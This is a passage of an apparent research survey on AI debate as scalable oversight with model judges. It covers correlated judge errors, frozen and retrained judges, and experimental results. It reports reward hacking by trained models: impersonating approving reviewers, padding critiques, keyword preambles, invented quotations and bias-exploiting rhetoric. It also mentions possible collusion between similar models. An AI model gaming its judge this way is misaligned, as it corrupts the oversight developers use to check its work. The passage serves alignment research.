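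The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out what happens when a judge's errors have a common cause. Suppose a judge misjudges each of nine pieces of evidence 10% of the time and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If a single blind spot causes the judge to misjudge all nine together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and more evidence doesn't help. Checking the pieces one at a time shows the same 10% error rate in both cases.

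A model judge can repeat the same mistake across several pieces of evidence even if they come from unconnected sources. Nine laboratories might test a drug separately, all using a statistical method that is unreliable for small samples. A judge that doesn't know about this weakness could approve all nine studies. If nine people each reviewed one study, some of them might know the method's limits. A debater with the same training as the judge may not know these limits either, in which case it won't object to any of the studies.

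The Kish formula, a standard tool in survey statistics, converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.01, no number of votes is worth more than 100 independent ones. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise this above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. He estimated that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

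Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people because he defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a misconception most of them shared would count as correct.

His figures are for several judges answering the same question. When one model assesses all the evidence in a debate, the relevant correlation is between that model's errors on different pieces of evidence. The same formula applies, but a developer would have to measure this correlation separately.

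The post's objection applies to the June 2025 preprint, the only version that contains Theorem 8.3. That theorem claimed the preprint's stricter form of stability, which a vote can achieve only if the errors are sufficiently independent. The July 2026 revision requires only ρ-stability, which a vote can achieve however correlated the errors are. If 99 pieces of evidence all support a claim, overturning the majority takes 50 errors, so ρ is about 2. If a judge misjudges each piece 10% of the time, the majority is therefore wrong at most about 20% of the time.

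That limit is reachable. If the judge misjudges a random 50 of the 99 pieces in a fifth of cases, and none in the rest, its average error rate is about 10% and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The post describes the worst case as a blind spot that affects every piece, but this pattern makes the majority wrong twice as often at the same average error rate. The revised completeness theorem still holds despite the objection, because it never assumed independent errors. But a majority vote over pieces all judged by one model may be less reliable than a single piece of evidence.

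### The case for a related judge

A related judge may understand the debaters' arguments better, because a model with similar training is more likely to know the terms and abbreviations it has to follow to answer a leaf question. Awuni and colleagues found that related text is more predictable, which fits this idea, but a judge can find a sentence predictable without understanding it. A direct test would compare related and unrelated judges of equal general ability on the same leaf questions.

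Shared errors are also harder to exploit on purpose. In the example with 1,000 leaf questions and independent errors, the debaters know of 90 questions that the judge gets wrong, and an opponent could steer every debate to one of them. If the errors coincide, the debaters can't identify any of the judge's 100 errors. Debates would then reach those errors about 10% of the time, unless training led the debaters to them by trial and error.

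A judge can't correct a mistake it also makes. Goel and colleagues studied a related form of supervision, in which a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy between the models. The experiments didn't include debates, but a judge's verdicts also serve as training labels for the debaters.

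Goel and colleagues also mention that similar models might cooperate or scheme together more easily, which would be a risk if copies of one model acted as both judge and debaters.

The better choice depends on how many of the judge's errors the debaters share and how well they can find the rest. A developer can estimate how many errors are shared by asking the judge, the honest debater and people the same sample of leaf questions, then counting how many questions fall into each cell of the table. Comparing only the judge with people would give the judge's total error rate, but would not show which errors the debater could recognise.

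## Can the judge stay fixed and weaker while the debaters train against it?

The proofs about debate compare strategies against a judge whose answers never change. In training, the debaters change thousands of times, and each change makes them slightly better at winning the judge's vote. A developer using a model judge has to decide whether to train the judge too, and either choice weakens the guarantee.

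If the developer freezes the model judge O′, it remains a single oracle, as the theorems require, but it also keeps its mistakes. The debaters can learn to exploit these mistakes without knowing about them in advance. If one of them happens to word a false claim in a way that the judge accepts, training rewards that wording and makes it more common.

This can happen quickly. Suppose one of a model's 50 possible answers to a question exploits a mistake by the judge and gets the highest score. If the model answers at random, it gives that answer 2% of the time. If it makes ten attempts and submits the one the judge scores highest, it submits that answer 18% of the time. With 20 attempts, this rises to 33%.

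If the developer instead retrains the judge to remove its mistakes, each update produces a new oracle. The theorems apply to each version separately, and the right answer and the honest strategy can differ between versions. No proof covers a debater that is trained against one version and then judged by the next.

The developer also needs a source for the corrections. Verdicts from past debates are easy to collect, but they contain the judge's own errors. Retraining the judge on its majority verdicts would make it always commit the errors it now makes most of the time. Training it on questions with known answers avoids this problem, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer yet, so the developer has to hope that what the judge learns carries over to them. A 2023 research update from Anthropic set out a plan to train the judge this way.

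### A frozen classifier as judge

Irving and colleagues trained the judge in their 2018 experiment in advance, then froze it. The judge was a neural network that identified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, but saw only a few pixels of each. It was trained on random selections of non-black pixels, and named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

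In the debate game, both debaters see the whole image. One commits to the true digit and the other to a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels. They can choose which pixels to show but can't misreport them. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves. It simulated 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so both sides played close to the best strategy against this particular network.

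The liar could choose any of the nine false digits, and the honest debater lost an image if the liar could win with any of them. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Much of this success came from making the liar commit to one digit. When the liar could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater won on only 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

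The lies that still worked were different from the judge's ordinary mistakes. On random pixels, the judge confused many different pairs of digits, but in the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a black spot where an 8 would have had ink. Testing the judge on random pixels would not have shown which lies would succeed.

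Irving and colleagues rejected training the judge and debaters together because it "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". To correct the judge after a game, someone has to know which digit the image shows, but debate is supposed to work when nobody knows the answer.

### Training against a model grader without an opponent

A language model that trains against a frozen judge can learn to score higher without getting better at the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A frozen judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence in the solution was the reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of the test problems before this training.

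| Frozen judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% |

Wang also trained the same model with the correct answers as the reward, and it still solved only 32% after 150 steps. The best judge may therefore not be the reason the model made no progress under it, but the weakest judges did cause the collapse. For the larger model, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

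Many of the accepted answers looked like ordinary solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41.

A judge can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen judge received the true answer with each response and scored the response from 1 to 5. The scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the trained model began adding extra brackets and HTML tags to its responses. A penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the problem, as did gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model have large effects on the reward.

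Exploits can also appear without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system for improving prompts. The judge gave high scores to certain keywords, and the system began to wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of them, which raised the scores without adding meaning.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks are easy to learn because exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on nearly every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. To test how well learning transfers, they cut the training data to a fifth. A model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge's verdicts, so the ability to convince the judge transferred more easily than the ability to solve the problems.

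### Adding an opponent

In a debate, the opponent gains by exposing these tricks. Arnesen and colleagues found early evidence that this helps the judge. Their debaters argued about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, stayed fixed and never trained on these debaters' transcripts. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate.

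Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters who did well with the first judge also did well with the second, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates. For models trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to the first judge. After training, debaters also quoted 96% more text from the stories than before, while the models trained without an opponent quoted 70% less.

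The opponent's replies seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two opposing cases written independently. The researchers also assigned each debater a side, so the experiment shows that the judge got better at picking the right side, but not that debaters learn to choose it themselves.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice chooses her own answer to a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers use the known answers only to measure the results.

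Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an approving reviewer. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stable accuracy is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the difference may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

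Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to such exploitation unless something restricts the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words on Bob's critiques prevented it, but they leave him little room to explain a subtle error. Prompting Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice.

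A frozen judge can also be hard to correct. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whichever side that verdict favoured. Bob improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have stuck too closely to its first assessment.

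Alice can improve even while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are unreliable, since it rejects most correct answers, but Alice's accuracy can still rise because she earns more reward on average by being right.

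It is unclear whether Bob also has to train. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found a different result. It approximated training by sampling many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those that scored best with a weaker Qwen judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critique prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques gave no measurable further improvement.

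Arcadia's main results cover only 28 questions. Its method treats each question separately, so it can't detect a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on others. This limitation could explain the disagreement if an untrained critic can handle isolated errors but not a trick that Alice has practised over thousands of problems. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

These experiments use simple exchanges of solution and critique instead of the recursive protocols in the theorems. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou implemented prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They describe the outcome as incentive misalignment, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

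### Letting the judge learn

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) trained the judge along with the provers, the models that try to convince it. They assumed the judge has correctly labeled examples, so it doesn't have to learn from its own verdicts.

One of their theorems shows that a judge and the single prover it questions satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the judge commits first and the prover responds. Both players' scores depend on the judge's worst case, not its average. A good judge, in this sense, remains reliable after the prover has trained against it. Correcting the judge after each successful trick doesn't by itself produce such a judge, because the prover may find another trick.

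In the main experiment, the judge had to decide whether a program met its specification or contained a planted bug. The provers were GPT-4o and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and both were retrained over eight rounds. The judge became modestly more accurate under every protocol, including debate, than when it was trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from protocols in which the judge questioned one prover or two provers on the same side.

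The debate runs also showed how an updated judge can reinforce its own bias. Each round of training used only exchanges from the previous round in which the judge had guessed correctly. The judge began by accepting too few programs, so the data contained few examples of correct acceptance, and each round made it less likely to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the judge's guesses with the true labels. This also reduced the share of programs that the judge got wrong on all ten attempts, and debate did particularly well. However, a developer wouldn't have true labels for the questions that most need debate.

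DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek's system for writing mathematical proofs, extends a limited supply of human labels without using debate. Experts graded a set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a verifier model to predict their grades and list each proof's errors. A verifier could give the right grade while inventing errors, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real. The verifier's grades then served as the reward for the model that writes the proofs.

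As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek retrained the verifier on new ones. In the last rounds, repeated runs of the verifier and its checker replaced the experts' grades. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard university contest. This shows that a model can learn a lot from a judge that changes during training. But an error that the verifier and its checker share could pass into the new labels.

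Corrections based on human labels may also fail to carry over to new cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### How strong should the judge be?

A judge as capable as the debaters does not invalidate any theorem, but it may not need their help. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a round in which Alice replies to Bob's critique. The extra round did not help with the standard judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the extra round helped, and Alice's accuracy came close to her accuracy with the standard judge and no extra round.

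The weakened judge was also easier to deceive. Without the extra round, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. A judge that can't check a quotation against a text it has been given can't reliably answer a leaf question either. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that debate beats one-sided persuasion only when the judge is above some capability threshold.

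It is less clear whether a judge's own ability matters more than the gap between it and the debaters. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang compared a 0.5-billion-parameter model under a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first judge was larger relative to the model it supervised, so if the gap were decisive, it should have resisted for at least as long. But after about 26 training steps it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the second judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

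Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the end, with a correlation of −0.69. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap statistically. In almost all of them, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained, so they provide little evidence about a judge much weaker than the debaters.

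A frozen judge falls further behind as the debaters improve. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Replacing the judge with a newer model would narrow the gap but also replace the oracle.

Even the best judge in Wang's table went from accepting 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 47% under training. That is far above the worst-case limit of about 0.8% for the protocol of Li and colleagues, but the limit applies to leaf questions, which should be much easier than grading a whole solution. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge may have to solve the problem itself, because a flaw in Alice's reasoning doesn't prove that her final answer is wrong. A recursive debate would ask the judge only about the disputed step, and its error rate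 on such questions after training could be far lower.

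## What have experiments with model judges found?

The theorems assume that the judge answers leaf questions correctly, but most experiments measure how often a model judge gets the whole question right. In these experiments, two models that haven't been trained to debate exchange a few short speeches about a question with a known answer. A third model reads the exchange and picks a side, and the researchers compare its accuracy with and without the debate.

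Experiments with untrained debaters test whether a model judge rules correctly at the end of an argument. They can't test the theorems' claims about equilibrium, because untrained debaters don't play their best strategies and often can't choose which answer to defend. Even if the judge usually rules correctly, honesty might stop winning once the debaters are trained. Wrong rulings wouldn't refute the theorems either. None of the experiments below uses a recursive protocol, so the judge always has to weigh a whole argument.

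The results also depend on the baseline. Some researchers compare debate with letting the judge answer alone, and others compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Zhang and colleagues note that both people and models judge less accurately under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If judges always believe such a consultant, they choose the right answer half the time, so debate can beat this baseline without being very accurate.

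### Hidden text and visible text

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions from this set. Michael and colleagues (2023) found a benefit when only the debaters could read the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used both model and human judges in this setting. Debates between stronger models made the weaker judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit.

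A judge that can't see the text starts with near-chance accuracy and gains a lot from one well-chosen quotation. Elasky and colleagues point out that the benefit shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of it comes from finding evidence instead of weighing arguments.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues report that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that models trained to answer questions directly may have little practice at judging debates.

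In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) again gave debaters evidence that the judges couldn't see, in this case scientific sources they could cite. People judged claims about COVID-19, and model judges also assessed 184 claims about the climate. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and models told to adopt a persona were more accurate than people. However, about 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have scored that well on them by accepting every claim.

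### People and models judging the same debates

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most direct test of replacing people with models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into such flights and then gave up on them.

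Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, so their first answers are the baseline. The table shows the results for 92 people and for models given no instructions about what to believe. Each model made about 200 judgements, covering both orders of the arguments.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change? |
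|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people mainly by correcting wrong answers. Of the 54 people who initially chose the false statement, 19 switched to the true one. Only 4 of the 38 who initially chose the true statement abandoned it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

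The models improved less than the people did, but all except Gemma finished at least as accurate. With only 92 people, the people's final score of 57.6% is within the range that guessing could produce. Carro and colleagues think the models already knew most of the facts from training, which left them little room to improve. The models' high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on questions it can't already answer.

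#### Models instructed to start with a false belief

The researchers wanted some judges to start out wrong, so they instructed each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. One false belief was that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Averaged over both instructions, the five larger models started at 50% to 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, and both gains were statistically significant. The other three changed by less than two points.

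These results weaken the contrast in the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two models improved significantly and ended with slightly higher scores than the people. The human gain of 16 points was larger, but with a sample of 92, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 26 points, which includes Gemini's gain of 10.

The models corrected false beliefs less often than people did. People who started with a false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct. With a false belief in its instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Carro and colleagues warn that the instructions may have conflicted, since the model was supposed to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief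 may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

#### The order of the arguments

The three small models lost accuracy largely because of the order in which they read the arguments. Without instructions about beliefs, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the comparison Carro and colleagues report for it.

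A judge can still qualify as an oracle even if the winner depends heavily on which debater speaks first. A developer can easily detect this order effect by showing the judge each debate in both orders, and could reject verdicts that change.

#### Voting and discussion

Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved most when their votes were combined. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by each judge's confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% with simple majority voting.

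The researchers formed these 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, including people from the other experiments, and the members never met. The 216 people gained about 13 percentage points on their own, so voting added roughly six more. Discussion among people who did meet made them more confident but no more accurate.

Voting improved accuracy much less for models than for humans. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and votes weighted by confidence, accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3%, and with seven copies it went from 63.1% to 62.1%. Neither change was significant. Human confidence was a useful signal, since people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. Models whose instructions gave them a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so weighting by confidence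 could reinforce their errors.

When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels combined models from several developers, but the researchers also gave each judge a different persona, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

#### Agreement with people

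The study scores people and models against an answer key rather than against each other, but their accuracy figures set a minimum for how often they disagree. If two judges choose between the same two statements, and one is right 96.0% of the time and the other 57.6%, they must give different answers at least 38% of the time. This is roughly the minimum for Gemini 3 Flash and a randomly chosen person, assuming both read a similar mix of debates.

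Gemini would imitate these people poorly, but replacing them with it on questions like these would make the verdicts more accurate because it would be a much better source of facts.

Carro and colleagues also note that experts didn't check their statements and that the questions test specialised knowledge more than long reasoning. Because they assigned the debaters fixed statements, their results describe average performance, not worst-case performance.

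### Checking an answer that the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues report the most favourable recent results for model judges on tasks with no hidden information. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual consultancy, where the model may have to defend an answer chosen by someone else.

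They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every solution therefore scores poorly, even if most solutions are correct.

The table shows how much the critic improved each judge's score. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which the verdict was right.

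| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

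In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Replacing the critic with a second independent advocate for the proposer's side didn't give that pair the same gain, even though it used a similar amount of computing.

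In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it had nothing useful to add. These judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. The judge therefore added little accuracy, and the result depended on a reliable critic. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic, it began to exploit the judge.

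### Choosing between two experts

Debate did much worse with weak judges on expert questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. The pairs of strong models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

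| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two experts | 49.2% |
| Two cases written independently | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

The judges' accuracy rose from 19.6% without debate to 49.2% with it. In a debate, however, the judge sees which two answers the experts support, and one of them is always right, so guessing between them would give 50%. On average, the arguments therefore helped the judges only by shortening the list of answers.

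The average combines very different results. GPT-4o-mini was right in 69.2% of the debates between GLM and Kimi on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the same debaters on Humanity's Last Exam, it was right in only 32.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the hardest questions, then, the debates may have made the wrong answer more convincing to this judge.

In Jiang and colleagues' joint procedure, the experts look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted the shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore had almost no influence on the outcome, and nearly all the errors came from experts agreeing on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, whereas the debate theorems are meant to hold when one debater is dishonest.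 Always trusting the more accurate expert in each pair would have scored higher, at 64.6%, but a developer would need to know which expert that was.

The joint procedure outperformed debate only with weak judges. In a further comparison with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was better by about 3 points for the stronger ones.

### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

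A debater can also gain an advantage through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. Two models debated for three turns each, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge to an early piece of information.

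Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted their verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Few people noticed the manipulation. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

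Before the human study, six models judged every debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The manipulated debates that people saw had therefore already swayed at least one model, and ordinary uses of jargon or length might have a weaker effect than the 8.6 points measured in the study.

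The selection also rules out a fair comparison of people and models, because every debate in the set had already swayed some model. Liu and colleagues planned such a comparison before collecting the data, but left it out of the paper. The verdicts they published show that some models switched sides far more often than others. Each model judged 32 debates that favoured the side it had rejected in the original version. GPT-5.4 switched sides in 23 of its 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.

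The debates were hard to judge even without manipulation. On the four original versions, the six models picked the real culprit in 13 of 24 verdicts. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

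### Related and unrelated judges

None of these studies was designed to vary the judge's lineage while keeping its ability the same. Elasky and colleagues used only judges from the debaters' own developer, so their results show that a related judge can benefit from debate, but not whether an unrelated one would benefit more.

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues happened to include one judge from the debaters' developer, Claude Sonnet 4. It lost 6.3 points, more than any of the other four large models. Carro and colleagues suggest that its ability may have been too close to the debaters', but one judge is too few to separate this from an effect of sharing a developer.

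In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged debates between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer as the judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge was right 34.7% of the time, close to the 36.4% it would have scored by always siding with GPT-4o. It did slightly worse on this test when neither debater came from its developer, so a bias toward its developer's models may not explain the low score.

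A judge may also share the debaters' opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the role of opinions in debate, using 145 moral and other subjective questions. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

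Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those that contradicted the debater's beliefs higher, especially in clarity and relevance. Debaters that could choose a side also tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality, which the researchers had designed to conflict with the debaters' beliefs.

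These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't measure whether the judge was right. Sincere debaters may also have won more often because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the same opinions as the debaters before the debate. Arguing sincerely would then often mean arguing for the side the judge already favored. Comparing the judge's initial opinions with its verdicts would help to separate the two explanations.

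## Which changes could restore a guarantee?

### Asking people about a random share of leaf questions

A developer who uses a model judge can still send some leaf questions to people. If the developer picks these questions at random, they can use the human answers to correct the training reward as well as to measure the model's error rate.

In prover-estimator debate, the judge's ruling on a leaf question is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let m′ be the model's ruling, m the ruling that people would give, and π the share of debates that the developer audits. A standard correction from survey statistics replaces the ruling in the reward with

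m′ + (a/π)(m − m′),

where a is 1 if the draw picks this debate and 0 otherwise. Suppose π is 5%, the model says yes, and people would say no. The reward then uses the model's 1 in 95% of cases and 1 − 20 = −19 in the other 5%. The average is 0, which is the human ruling. Each debater's average payoff is therefore the same as if people had ruled on every leaf, and the published theorem applies with people as the oracle, however often the model is wrong. The published protocol doesn't include this correction.

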